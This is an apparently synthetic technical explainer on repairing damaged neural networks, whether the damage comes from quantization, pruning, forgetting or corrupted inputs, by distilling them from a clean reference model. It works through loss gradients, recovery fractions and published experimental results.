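# Repairing Degraded Neural Networks by Distillation from a Clean Reference

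## Damaged networks, clean references and the measure of repair

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training runs the network on many examples and gradually changes the weights until the outputs are mostly right. The trained network stays accurate only under conditions close to those of its training. A change in the data it receives, its weights or the memory it carries from one input to the next can sharply reduce its accuracy.

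One way to repair a degraded network is to train it to imitate a network that still works. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, and they first used it to shrink large models. Several other repairs need less computation and no such training, including restoring saved weights and averaging out noisy outputs. The choice of repair depends first on where the network is damaged.

### Inputs, weights and running state

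A network's inputs can change even when the network doesn't. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) mentions dust slowly gathering on a camera. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it now receives. *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes a diagnostic network that learned from one hospital's images and makes mistakes on another's. Input corruption is a narrower term for changes such as noise, blur or a sensor offset, which alter the input but not the right answer. For example, fog in a photo of a dog doesn't change the correct label.

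Weight damage is an unwanted change to a network's parameters. The usual cause is compression. To run a language model on a laptop, a developer may store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 (quantization) or delete some weights (pruning). Quantization can harm one skill much more than another. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) quantized Gemma-4-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, in this way. Its accuracy on a tool-use test fell from 51.55% to 40.21%, while its science score fell only from 52.66% to 51.08%. Faulty memory chips can also damage weights, and so can further training, which may overwrite earlier skills (catastrophic forgetting). An attacker may change weights on purpose, for instance to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

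Running state is whatever a network carries forward while it operates. A recurrent network works through a sequence one step at a time and passes a block of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. Voice assistants often depend on such a memory, and Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf (2026), in *Beyond Fresh Starts*, report that long silences in a conversation harm the speech recognisers behind them. In *Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models* (2019), a recogniser trained on short search queries got 4.9% of words wrong on such queries and 49.0% wrong on long audiobook speech, mostly by leaving words out. When the researchers passed the memory from one training example to another, these omissions fell from 43.6 percentage points to 6.9, which suggests that the memory, more than the sound of the audiobooks, was the main cause. *Understanding and Improving Length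 Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) suggests that such failures occur because long sequences push the memory to values that never arose during training, where the network is not guaranteed to work well.

Parameters that a system adjusts in deployment can drift in much the same way. In test-time adaptation, a network keeps updating some of its weights on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, so its mistakes feed into the next update. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) ran one such method on a stream of corrupted images. It averaged 27.3% accuracy over a single pass, compared with 18.0% for the same network without adaptation, but only 7.9% over twenty passes. Press and colleagues call it collapse when an adapting network becomes less accurate than one that never adapted. This damage accumulates during use, and an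 untouched copy of the original weights normally still exists.

### Distillation and the cheaper repairs

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to replace a group of networks that was too cumbersome to deploy with a single network. An image classifier assigns a probability to every class, and even the small probabilities of the wrong classes carry information. A BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. They trained the single network to reproduce all of these probabilities as well as the correct label. Because the larger system supplies the probabilities, the single network can also be trained on examples without human labels.

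Repair uses the same procedure but gives the networks different roles. The clean reference, called the teacher in the distillation literature, is a network that still behaves as wanted, or a stored record of such a network's outputs or activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to its output). The student is the network under repair. It is trained to reproduce the reference's outputs or activations on a set of inputs called the repair data. In Liu and colleagues' general description, some operation degrades a good model, the student starts from the degraded weights, and training reduces the mismatch between the student's output probabilities and those of a model that retains the lost ability.

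When only the inputs have changed, the student can start with undamaged weights. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) used paired distillation with two copies of one image network. They froze one copy as the reference and gave it clean photographs, then trained the other on distorted versions of the same photographs until its internal activations resembled the reference's.

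Four inference-time heuristics, or rules of thumb for a network already in use, are alternatives to distillation. A reset returns weights or running state to a stored earlier value. The method of Press and colleagues resets on a fixed schedule, while *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) proposes resetting when a detector signals drift. Smoothing averages outputs, states or weights over time, or over several noisy copies of one input. Dropout masking sets some of the network's units to zero while it runs, either at random or by choice. Clipping forces activations or weights back into a fixed range.

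Smoothing over time usually takes the form of an exponential moving average:

m_t = a·m_(t−1) + (1−a)·z_t

Here z_t is the newest value at step t, m_t is the smoothed value, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average moves. At a = 0 the average simply copies the newest value, and at a = 1 it never changes. Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly gives

m_t = a^t·m_0 + (1−a)·(z_t + a·z_(t−1) + a²·z_(t−2) + … + a^(t−1)·z_1)

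so older values count for less and less. With a = 0.999, a common choice in test-time adaptation, the newest value contributes 0.1% and the influence of any one value halves about every 693 steps. The starting value m_0 keeps a share of 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. That last property matters when z stands for a student's weights and m for its teacher's. Sójka and colleagues point out that such a teacher in time loses its anchor to the original network and absorbs the student's errors, and at that point it has stopped being a clean reference.

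### The recovery fraction

Gains in accuracy are hard to compare between experiments, because ten points mean one thing when the damage cost twelve and another when it cost fifty. The recovery fraction expresses a repair as a share of what the damage took away:

recovery fraction = (repaired − degraded) / (clean − degraded)

Suppose an image classifier scores 76% on clean images and 40% on foggy ones, and a repair raises the foggy score to 67%. The fog lowered the score by 36 points and the repair restored 27 of them, so the recovery fraction is 27/36 = 0.75. The fraction is 0 if the repair leaves the score unchanged, 1 if it restores all the lost points, and negative if it lowers the score further. When the damage is to the network's weights, the clean score is the undamaged network's score on the same test.

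Hinton and colleagues used a similar measure in their speech-recognition experiments. A single network classified 58.9% of short audio frames correctly, an ensemble of ten such networks classified 61.1%, and a single network distilled from the ensemble classified 60.8%. The distilled network kept 1.9 points of the ensemble's 2.2-point gain, or 86%. The baseline was an ordinary, undamaged network, but the calculation is the same for a damaged one.

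The recovery fraction becomes unreliable when the damage is small. In Liu and colleagues' quantization experiment, science accuracy dropped by only 1.58 points, and distillation then raised it by 8.09, giving a fraction of 5.1. A network cannot recover more than it lost, so most of the gain must have been new learning from the science training. When they pruned half the weights instead, the tool-use score stayed at 51.55%, which makes the denominator zero and the fraction undefined. Reports should therefore always give the three underlying scores alongside the fraction.

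Corrupted inputs require a fourth score, the repaired network's accuracy on clean inputs. The formula omits it, but a repair can raise accuracy in fog while lowering it in good weather. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, found this loss of clean accuracy in earlier adaptation methods and noted that real streams often contain both kinds of input. Suppose that the classifier above scores 70% on clean images after its repair instead of 76%. If one image in ten is foggy, the repair lowers overall accuracy from 72.4% to 69.7%. It raises overall accuracy only when more than about 18% of images are foggy, although its recovery fraction is 0.75 whatever the share of foggy images. Some studies do not report accuracy on clean inputs. The results tables of Alexis and colleagues, for example, list accuracy on distorted images only. Their method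 also produces a separate network for each type of distortion, so an operator would have to know which one to use.

### ImageNet-C

Many experiments on corrupted inputs use the same test set, ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition with 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of corruption by computer, each at five levels of severity. The result is 75 damaged copies of the validation set. The corruptions fall into four groups:

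| Group | Corruptions | An everyday cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A camera that moves quickly |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice crystals on a lens |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lossy image compression |

Severity has a large effect on the scores. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 76.1% accuracy on clean ImageNet. Press and colleagues measured 18.0% accuracy for a ResNet-50 at severity 5, the highest level, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Studies of deployment often join these 15 sets into one long stream. A result "on ImageNet-C" may refer to severity 5 alone or to all five levels.

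Some papers report the mean corruption error (mCE) instead of accuracy. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, which means it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. A second version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, to isolate the decline that corruption causes. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw negligible change in this version from AlexNet to the ResNet family, so the newer networks' better mCE mostly reflected better recognition in general.

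Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to test networks on corruptions not seen in training, and they discourage training on those corruptions. A repair experiment in which the student is trained on fog and then tested on fog demonstrates recovery from a known fault, which is useful but easier than handling an unfamiliar one. The benchmark is also much less informative about models trained on web data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C* that large web image collections already contain blur, noise and compression artefacts like those in ImageNet-C, and that recent models' scores on it are levelling off. Its results remain informative about networks trained only on clean ImageNet, which most adaptation studies use.

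### Why not reload the clean reference?

If a working copy exists, the obvious repair, and often the right one, is to load it and discard the damaged network. This is enough to fix a temporary memory error in a stored weight. Resetting a network's running state is the same kind of repair, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that clearing a speech recogniser's state at every turn of a conversation throws away useful context. Their best method of keeping that context cut word errors at the start of utterances by 15–21% in relative terms. Distillation is useful in the four situations where reloading fails or its drawbacks are too great.

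Reloading the network does not help when the inputs have changed. The ResNet-50 that scores 18.0% on severely corrupted images is itself the clean reference, so a fresh copy will score the same. The reference is useful in paired distillation only because the researchers give it the clean version of each image.

Reloading the weights also fails when a hardware fault is permanent. A memory cell stuck at one value will corrupt the fresh weight just as it corrupted the old one, so the network has to learn to work around the fault with the weights it can still change.

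The reference may be too large to deploy, which is the problem Hinton and colleagues originally addressed. A model with twelve billion weights takes up about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 6 gigabytes at 4 bits. An operator whose device has 8 gigabytes of memory cannot run the 16-bit model on it, but can use that model on another machine to train the 4-bit one.

Finally, the damaged network may have learned something worth keeping. Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model first on science questions and then on tool use, which made it worse at the science questions. They then distilled the model separately from two references, the original base model and the copy saved after the science training.

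| Version of the model | Science accuracy | Tool-use accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy, after science training | 59.96% | 19.59% |
| After tool-use training | 37.87% | 64.95% |
| Distilled from the base model | 61.54% | 65.98% |
| Distilled from the saved science copy | 65.48% | 57.73% |

Reloading the saved copy would restore 22 points in science but lose 45 in tool use. Distillation from the base model kept both skills, while distillation from the science copy gave a better science score but lost about 7 points in tool use. The evidence is preliminary because the comparison includes no spread over repeated runs and the manuscript's description of the experiments still contains a to-do note. Both distilled versions also scored higher in science than the saved copy, so some of their gain is probably new learning rather than recovery.

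## How distillation changes a damaged network, and which inputs it needs

Distillation repairs a network through a series of small updates. In each update, the damaged network (the student) and the clean reference process the same input from the repair data. The loss is a single number that measures the difference between their outputs, and it is zero when they agree. The training program computes how the loss would change if each of the student's weights were slightly larger (the gradient), then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The reference's weights don't change. Because the procedure never compares the two networks' weights, it doesn't locate the damage and only reduces its effects on the inputs in the repair data.

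### One update in numbers

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each possible answer, its logit, which may be positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Hinton and colleagues used a version with an adjustable temperature T:

s_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the student's logit for answer i and s_i is its probability. The reference's probabilities r_i come from its own logits v_i by the same formula. Networks normally run at T = 1, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. If a reference gives three answers probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 at T = 1, the same logits give 0.46, 0.30 and 0.23 at T = 4. The first answer goes from 16 times as likely as the third to twice as likely.

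The higher temperature gives small probabilities more effect on the loss. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3. At T = 1, that probability is too close to zero to have much effect. Both networks use the high temperature while the student trains, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards.

The usual loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference to the student:

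KL(r‖s) = Σ_i r_i · ln(r_i / s_i)

Only the term −Σ_i r_i · ln s_i in the loss depends on the student. At T = 1, ln s_i equals z_i minus the logarithm of Σ_j exp(z_j). Because the reference's probabilities add to 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit z_i is s_i − r_i, the student's probability minus the reference's.

Suppose that damage has left the student with probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 for the same three answers, so that its top answer is now the second one. An update of size 1 subtracts the gradient from the logits:

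| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| Damaged student | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.542 |
| Gradient (student − reference) | −0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | |
| Student after one update | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.184 |
| Student after two updates | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.069 |

One update restores the correct top answer. Training on the correct label alone would start with a similar gradient of −0.70, 0.60 and 0.10, but it would keep raising A's probability toward 1. With the reference, the gradient shrinks as the student's probability for A approaches 0.80, and the student also learns that B is three times as likely as C. In a real network, training changes weights that many inputs share instead of setting the logits directly, so repairing one answer can alter others.

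At other temperatures the gradient is (s_i − r_i)/T. When T is large, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, and if each network's logits average zero, the gradient becomes approximately

(z_i − v_i) / (N·T²)

where N is the number of possible answers. Distillation at a high temperature therefore amounts to matching the logits by least squares, including the logits of very unlikely answers. The formula also shows that raising T weakens the gradient by a factor of T². Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by T² to compensate when they combine it with ordinary training on labels, and they generally got the best results with a low weight on the labels.

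The best temperature depended on the size of the student. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while students with only 30 did best between 2.5 and 4. Hinton and colleagues take this to suggest that a student too small to learn everything benefits from ignoring the most unlikely answers. A repaired network is often the same size as its reference, so it has less need to ignore those answers.

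A student can also match the reference's internal activations. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ShiftKD*, divide distillation methods into those that match final outputs, those that match an intermediate layer or a summary of it, and those that match relations between inputs. A relation loss, for example, requires two photos with similar activations in the reference to have similar activations in the student. The simplest activation loss is the squared distance between the two networks' activations h at one layer:

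L_act = ‖h_student(x) − h_reference(x)‖²

This loss suits repair because the student usually began as a copy of the reference, so each unit has a counterpart in the same position. Networks of different widths need a conversion between their layers. Matching a layer close to the damage gives a direct signal there, but it can constrain the student more than the repair requires, since two networks can reach the same answer through different activations. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 30 methods under distribution shift and found that few worked in all conditions and that matching outputs alone was sometimes enough.

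### Errors that the repair data leave untouched

A network with a single layer and no softmax shows why the choice of inputs matters so much. The reference multiplies an input x by its weights W_reference, and the student multiplies the same input by W_student. Call the difference between the weights D. The outputs then differ by D·x, and a squared loss for this input is ½‖D·x‖². Its gradient with respect to the student's weights is D·x·xᵀ, and the average over the repair data is

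gradient = (W_student − W_reference) · E[xxᵀ]

The matrix E[xxᵀ] contains the average product of every pair of input features. If a feature is zero in all of the repair data, its row and column in this matrix are zero, and so is the gradient for every weight attached to that feature. Training therefore never corrects those weights, even if the loss reaches zero.

The same applies to combinations of features. For example, a network might read two temperature sensors that always agree in the repair data. Damage has raised the weight on the first sensor by 0.3 and lowered the weight on the second by 0.3. The two errors cancel whenever the sensors agree, so the loss is zero and training doesn't change the weights. The output is wrong when the sensors disagree, such as when one is in the sun and the other in the shade. In general, an error along a direction v persists if v·x = 0 for every input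 x in the repair data.

Distillation is slow to correct errors along directions in which the repair inputs are small but not zero. Each update with step size η multiplies the remaining error along a principal direction of the inputs by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the average squared size of the inputs along that direction. With η = 0.5, the error halves at every update if λ = 1, takes about 138 updates to halve if λ = 0.01, and stays the same if λ = 0. Adding a softmax changes the speed, but errors along directions with λ = 0 still remain because every update is a combination of the repair inputs.

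Inputs to a deep network share hidden units, so training on one set of inputs can change the outputs on another, sometimes for the better. Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from a student's training data. The student then made 206 errors on the MNIST test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these errors occurred because the student's fixed offset for the answer "3" had become much too low. After the researchers raised this offset by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. It had apparently learned most of what it needed from the small probabilities that the reference gave to "3" on images of other digits. However, the researchers chose the offset using the test set, so the correction relied on information that an operator without any threes would not have.

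A more extreme omission left more errors even after correction. A student trained only on 7s and 8s had an error rate of 47.3%, and a similar correction reduced it only to 13.2%.

A student can also have low loss on the repair data but make large errors on other inputs. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, tried to recover a network's exact weights by training students on its outputs. The reference network had one hidden layer of 512 units and about 407,000 parameters. After training on 60,000 MNIST images, the students matched its outputs on those images with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but their error on pictures of clothing was about 5.

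Tripling the number of inputs with rotated images, flipped images or ordinary random noise left some hidden units far from their counterparts in the reference. Beiser and colleagues' explanation is that each hidden unit adds up 784 weighted pixels, so noise that is positive in some pixels and negative in others mostly cancels out. They then used noise with the same sign in every pixel of an image, which shifts the sum, and the students recovered every hidden unit almost exactly. The repair data must therefore vary the input to each hidden unit, which is the deep-network equivalent of covering every direction. A practical repair needs less variation, because the student only has to agree with the reference on inputs that will occur in use.

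### Repair data that the student writes itself

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text so far, called the prefix. Each prefix is therefore a separate input. A damaged model's mistakes lead it to prefixes that a healthy model would rarely produce, so training a student only on the reference's text covers few, if any, of them.

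On-policy distillation addresses this gap. The student writes a response to a prompt, the reference computes its own token probabilities at every prefix in that response, and an update moves the student towards them. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two networks:

KL(s‖r) = Σ_i s_i · ln(s_i / r_i)

The training program can estimate the student's divergence from the reference using only the tokens that the student wrote. For each token, it computes ln s − ln r, where s is the probability the student gave the token and r is the probability the reference gave it. If the result is positive, the student gave the token a higher probability than the reference did, and the update lowers the student's probability.

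Forward KL weights each answer by the reference's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. The derivative of the reverse KL with respect to the student's logit z_i is

s_i · [ln(s_i / r_i) − KL(s‖r)]

For the damaged student in the earlier example, this gives −0.48, 0.47 and 0.01, nearly the same as the forward gradient. The two losses give very different gradients when damage has reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. Suppose the student's probability for answer A has fallen to 0.0001. The table gives the change in each logit after an update of size 1.

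| | Answer A (right) | Answer B (wrong) | Answer C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Damaged student | 0.0001 | 0.8999 | 0.1000 |
| Change under forward KL | +0.800 | −0.750 | −0.050 |
| Change under reverse KL | +0.001 | −0.100 | +0.099 |

Reverse KL lowers the probability of B, but almost all of the compensating increase goes to C, which is also wrong and already twice as likely in the student as in the reference. The increase for the right answer is about 750 times smaller than under forward KL. Sampling leads to the same result, because a student that gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts almost never produces an example of it for the reference to score.

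He, Chang and colleagues (2026) prove in *PIVOTOPD* that this signal vanishes as the student's probability for the right action approaches zero. They also measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, failed 111 of 140 tasks. In 72 of those failures it made what the researchers call a pivotal mistake, an action that took it further from completing the task or made the task impossible. Most of these mistakes were recoverable. When the researchers replayed the 72 failures without intervening, the model succeeded 8% of the time. It succeeded 59% of the time when they replaced the first pivotal mistake with the right action, and 58% when they left the mistake in place but forced the right action on the next two turns.

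They then trained the model with on-policy distillation for 120 updates. The reference was a copy of the same model with extra information in its prompt, so the aim was to teach a new skill rather than restore a lost one. The overall failure rate fell from 79% to 56% of tasks, but failures with a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The median probability of the original mistake dropped from 0.999 to below 0.00001. But the probability of the right action stayed below 0.01 at every pivotal turn, so a batch of eight attempts had less than an 8% chance of including it. Training raised the right action's median probability by ten orders of magnitude, which was still too little to change what the model did at those turns, but suggests that the formula for a single decision omits some help from training on other turns.

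He and colleagues use the reference to generate the missing examples. At the turns after a mistake, a copy of the student that is given a hint about the right action generates the response, and the student trains on this response without the hint, using a forward KL loss. In ALFWorld, a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with the full method completed 73.7% of tasks on average, compared with 64.5% when reverse KL replaced forward KL at those turns. A version trained only on avoiding mistakes, with a larger weight on that part of the loss, reached 72.5%. The ablation thus supports using forward KL over reverse KL at these turns more strongly than it supports including these turns in training at all.

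The choice of loss for a damaged network should therefore depend on how much of the skill is left. On-policy distillation with reverse KL can strengthen a right answer that the student still gives occasionally. If the student almost never gives the right answer, the repair data should include examples from the reference.

### The choice of prompts

The operator still chooses the prompts in on-policy distillation, and a bad choice can damage the student further. *Beyond Prompt Count* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B to match a copy of itself trained further on programming. The student initially averaged 53.30 on three coding tests, and the reference scored 61.80. One run used a single prompt, a simple exercise to output A + B if A divides B and B − A otherwise. The student's score rose to 55.20 after 25 updates, then fell to 50.03 after 100.

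The researchers then continued training this degraded student with the same reference and 48 prompts. After another 100 updates, it scored 63.16, higher than both the original student and the reference. The recovery fraction is (63.16 − 50.03)/(53.30 − 50.03), or about 4.0, so most of the gain was new learning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the damage was reversible, but it does not measure well how completely distillation restores a lost ability.

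The recovered student had also trained for twice as long as a student that used the 48 prompts from the start and scored 61.79 after 100 updates. To test whether extra training alone could explain such a recovery, Wang and colleagues ran a separate mathematics experiment with a 30-billion-parameter reference and a 4-billion-parameter student. They trained the student for 15 updates on either GSM8K (primary-school word problems) or DeepMath (harder mathematics), and then for 15 more on the same set or the other one.

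| First 15 updates | Next 15 updates | Average score on four tests |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 43.77 |
| GSM8K | DeepMath | 51.75 |
| DeepMath | GSM8K | 46.38 |
| DeepMath | DeepMath | 51.98 |

All four students had the same number of updates, with the optimiser (the program that sets the size of each weight change) restarted halfway through. Continuing with DeepMath was better than continuing with GSM8K by 7.98 points after a first stage on GSM8K and by 5.60 points after a first stage on DeepMath.

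This comparison used equal numbers of updates but not equal amounts of text, because the student writes longer answers to harder problems. Another control, with a single stage of training, compared the two datasets at similar amounts of text. GSM8K gave an average score of 44.01 with 1.19 million tokens and 44.84 with 16.14 million, while DeepMath gave 51.02 with 16.63 million. The content of the problems evidently mattered more than the amount of text. These controls do not test repair directly, however. The mathematics student was never degraded, since its first stage on GSM8K had raised its average from about 38 to 44, and the degraded code model had no comparison run that continued with its original prompt.

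Coverage also depends little on the number of prompts. Four other coding prompts, each used alone, gave scores between 57.95 and 61.37. Using all 22,618 prompts in the collection gave 61.89, almost the same as using 48. A single prompt can provide broad coverage in on-policy distillation because the student writes a new response each time, which gives the reference new prefixes to score. In one mathematics experiment, replacing 4 of 48 GSM8K prompts with DeepMath prompts raised the score from 33.87 to 40.00, and using those four DeepMath prompts alone gave 40.02.

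Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the student and the 30-billion-parameter reference as the KL divergence on fixed pieces of text. Training on coding prompts closed 42.30% of the gap on coding text but only 1.13% of the gap on mathematics. Training on GSM8K prompts widened the gap on mathematics by 13.64%. Training a deep network can create errors in directions that the repair data do not contain, whereas in the single-layer example it can only leave existing errors there uncorrected.

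Operators can't easily predict which prompts will work. Wang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing mathematics prompts for a smaller model, including by difficulty, by length and by disagreement between student and reference. Uniform random selection had the highest average with both 8 and 48 prompts, though the differences were small. Selecting prompts this way needed no computation, while the most compute-intensive method used 47.7 hours of GPU time. Other methods did better in some of their other experiments. A random sample from a broad collection is a reasonable default if the operator tests the student during training and can go back to an earlier copy.

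Distillation restored the models' behaviour without undoing the weight changes that had caused the problem. Wang and colleagues compared the degraded code model, before and after recovery, with the student that had used the 48 prompts from the start. Recovery reduced the distance between their outputs by about 71% but increased the distance between their weights by about 15%. Across 43 saved models from several experiments, the changes in the students' outputs pointed in nearly the same direction as the reference's (a median cosine of 0.859, where 1 means the same direction), but the changes in their weights were almost unrelated to the reference's (0.069).

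### Students that fall short of the reference

Even with suitable repair data, a student may be too small to learn to match its reference. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) found that small image classifiers disagreed most with the largest references and were least accurate after training with them. They concluded that the students lacked the capacity to imitate such large networks. A student that has lost many of its weights could have the same problem.

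Limited capacity does not fully explain why students fail to match their references. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students with the same structure as the reference, so the reference's own weights would have given a perfect match. For a small network on handwritten digits, student and reference agreed on more than 99% of test images. For ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even with tens of thousands of additional synthetic images.

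Stanton and colleagues considered two possible causes. The training images might not contain enough information to identify the reference's behaviour, or training might fail to find a good solution even on those images. Additional images helped only a little. With a group of five networks as the reference, the best method of varying the training images gave 86% agreement on the test set, compared with 84.5% for simple crops and flips at the same temperature. Training on images the reference had never seen gave about 85%.

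The larger problem was that students did not fully match the reference even on the images they trained on. In a simplified experiment with ResNet-20, student and reference agreed on only 78.95% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000 passes, at least ten times the usual number. More varied images made matching harder. With a combination of rotations, flips and colour changes, ResNet-56 students agreed with a single reference on just 60% of their training images. But the same combination gave better agreement on new images than some easier sets did. Varied repair data can therefore show the student more of the reference's behaviour while making that behaviour harder to learn.

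The starting weights made a large difference. Stanton and colleagues trained students from a mix of the reference's final weights and random ones. When the reference's share was 25% or less, the students settled on a poor solution, but at 37.5% they reached nearly 100% agreement with the reference. This is encouraging for repair because a damaged network usually keeps much of the original's weights, whereas most distillation research starts from random ones. It doesn't guarantee that repair will work, because mixing in random weights is an artificial kind of damage and the threshold comes from one small network on one set of images. Heavy pruning or long further training may move a student too far from the reference.

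Starting students from the reference's initial random weights did not make them agree with it more often. They agreed with it on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students with unrelated starting weights. Batch normalisation layers store running averages of their activations. Stanton and colleagues found that two networks with these layers and identical weights can give different predictions if their stored averages differ, so a repair that copies the reference's final weights may have to restore those averages as well.

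Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Knowledge distillation* that students did best when both networks received the same view of each image and training continued for a long time. With fixed outputs from the reference, the distillation loss was much lower but the students did worse on new images. Using stored outputs as the clean reference is risky because they may no longer fit an image after the training program has cropped it differently. Paired distillation deliberately gives the two networks different views to teach the student to ignore a corruption.

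Long training with a reference helps less when data are plentiful. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that language models trained on many tokens did no better with the best reference than with ordinary training on the same text, and did worse with other references. The reference's detailed outputs help a repair more when the data set is small.

Researchers disagree about how much matching the reference more closely improves accuracy. Stanton and colleagues found that students sometimes became more accurate than a reference with the same architecture because they failed to copy it, although closer matching tended to help when the reference was a more accurate group of networks. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong correlation between agreement and the benefit of distillation across data sets of different sizes, even though agreement never reached 100%. In language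 models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation. The quality of the reference may explain part of the difference. According to the theoretical analysis in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a student can move closer to its reference while its error on the real task stays the same. A falling distillation loss therefore doesn't prove that the repair worked, and the student still needs to be tested on the task itself.

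## Recovering from compression, forgetting and hardware faults

Compression, further training and hardware faults all change a network's weights, but they limit repair to different degrees. Quantization shifts every weight a little, and pruning removes some weights permanently. Further training changes the weights but leaves them all adjustable, while a permanent hardware fault leaves some stuck at wrong values. In each case, the clean reference predates the damage.

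### Quantization

NVFP4, a number format for recent Nvidia processors, stores each weight in 4 bits and gives every block of 16 weights a shared scale factor. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so training can't adjust it slightly. The training program therefore keeps a high-precision copy of the student's weights, rounds the copied weights each time the student processes an input, and applies the gradient to the unrounded copy. Over many updates, some weights move far enough to round to a different value. *QATFactory* (2026), a software framework for this kind of training, starts the student from the reference's weights and minimises the forward KL divergence. It can train all the quantized weights, which requires two full copies of the model, or only small added matrices called low-rank adapters (LoRA).

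The older alternative, quantization-aware training, uses the same rounding but trains on the correct answers in a data set. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, compared the two methods on several of Nvidia's language models. They trained one of these, the 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron Super V1, on about 0.3 billion tokens from its original fine-tuning data. On new text, quantization-aware training gave the same error against the labels as the original model (0.408), while distillation gave a slightly higher error (0.416). But the KL divergence from the original model was 0.311 after quantization-aware training and 0.004 after distillation, so quantization-aware training had produced a model that predicted the text as well as the original but with different output probabilities.

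The difference had a large effect on harder tests. AIME25 is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model and test | Original | Quantized | After ordinary training | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1, AIME25 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama Nemotron Super V1, GPQA Diamond | 66.5 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
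| AceReason Nemotron 7B, AIME25 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| AceReason Nemotron 7B, LiveCodeBench | 54.3 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 53.3 |

The recovery fractions for distillation are 0.97, 0.55, 0.69 and 0.57. Those for ordinary training are 0.67 and 0.27 on the first model and about −2.6 on both tests of the second, where it did more harm than the quantization. AceReason's training had ended with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for right answers. The repair data came from an earlier stage, so training on its answers taught the model to behave as it had before reinforcement learning. Distillation used the same text only as input and took its targets from the finished model. Xin and colleagues found that ordinary training could match distillation on a vision-language model fine-tuned in a single stage.

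The reported scores are probably a little high, because Xin and colleagues chose among ten saved versions of each model using the same benchmarks. The choice of repair data made little difference. AceReason scored 62.0 on AIME25 after distillation on programming data alone, the same as with mathematics and programming data together. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, coding prompts closed hardly any of the gap in mathematics. Xin and colleagues explain their result by arguing that the reference's probabilities carry implicit knowledge of all its skills. The size of the damage may matter as much, since quantization had lowered AceReason's score by only a few points and the same rounding errors affect both skills.

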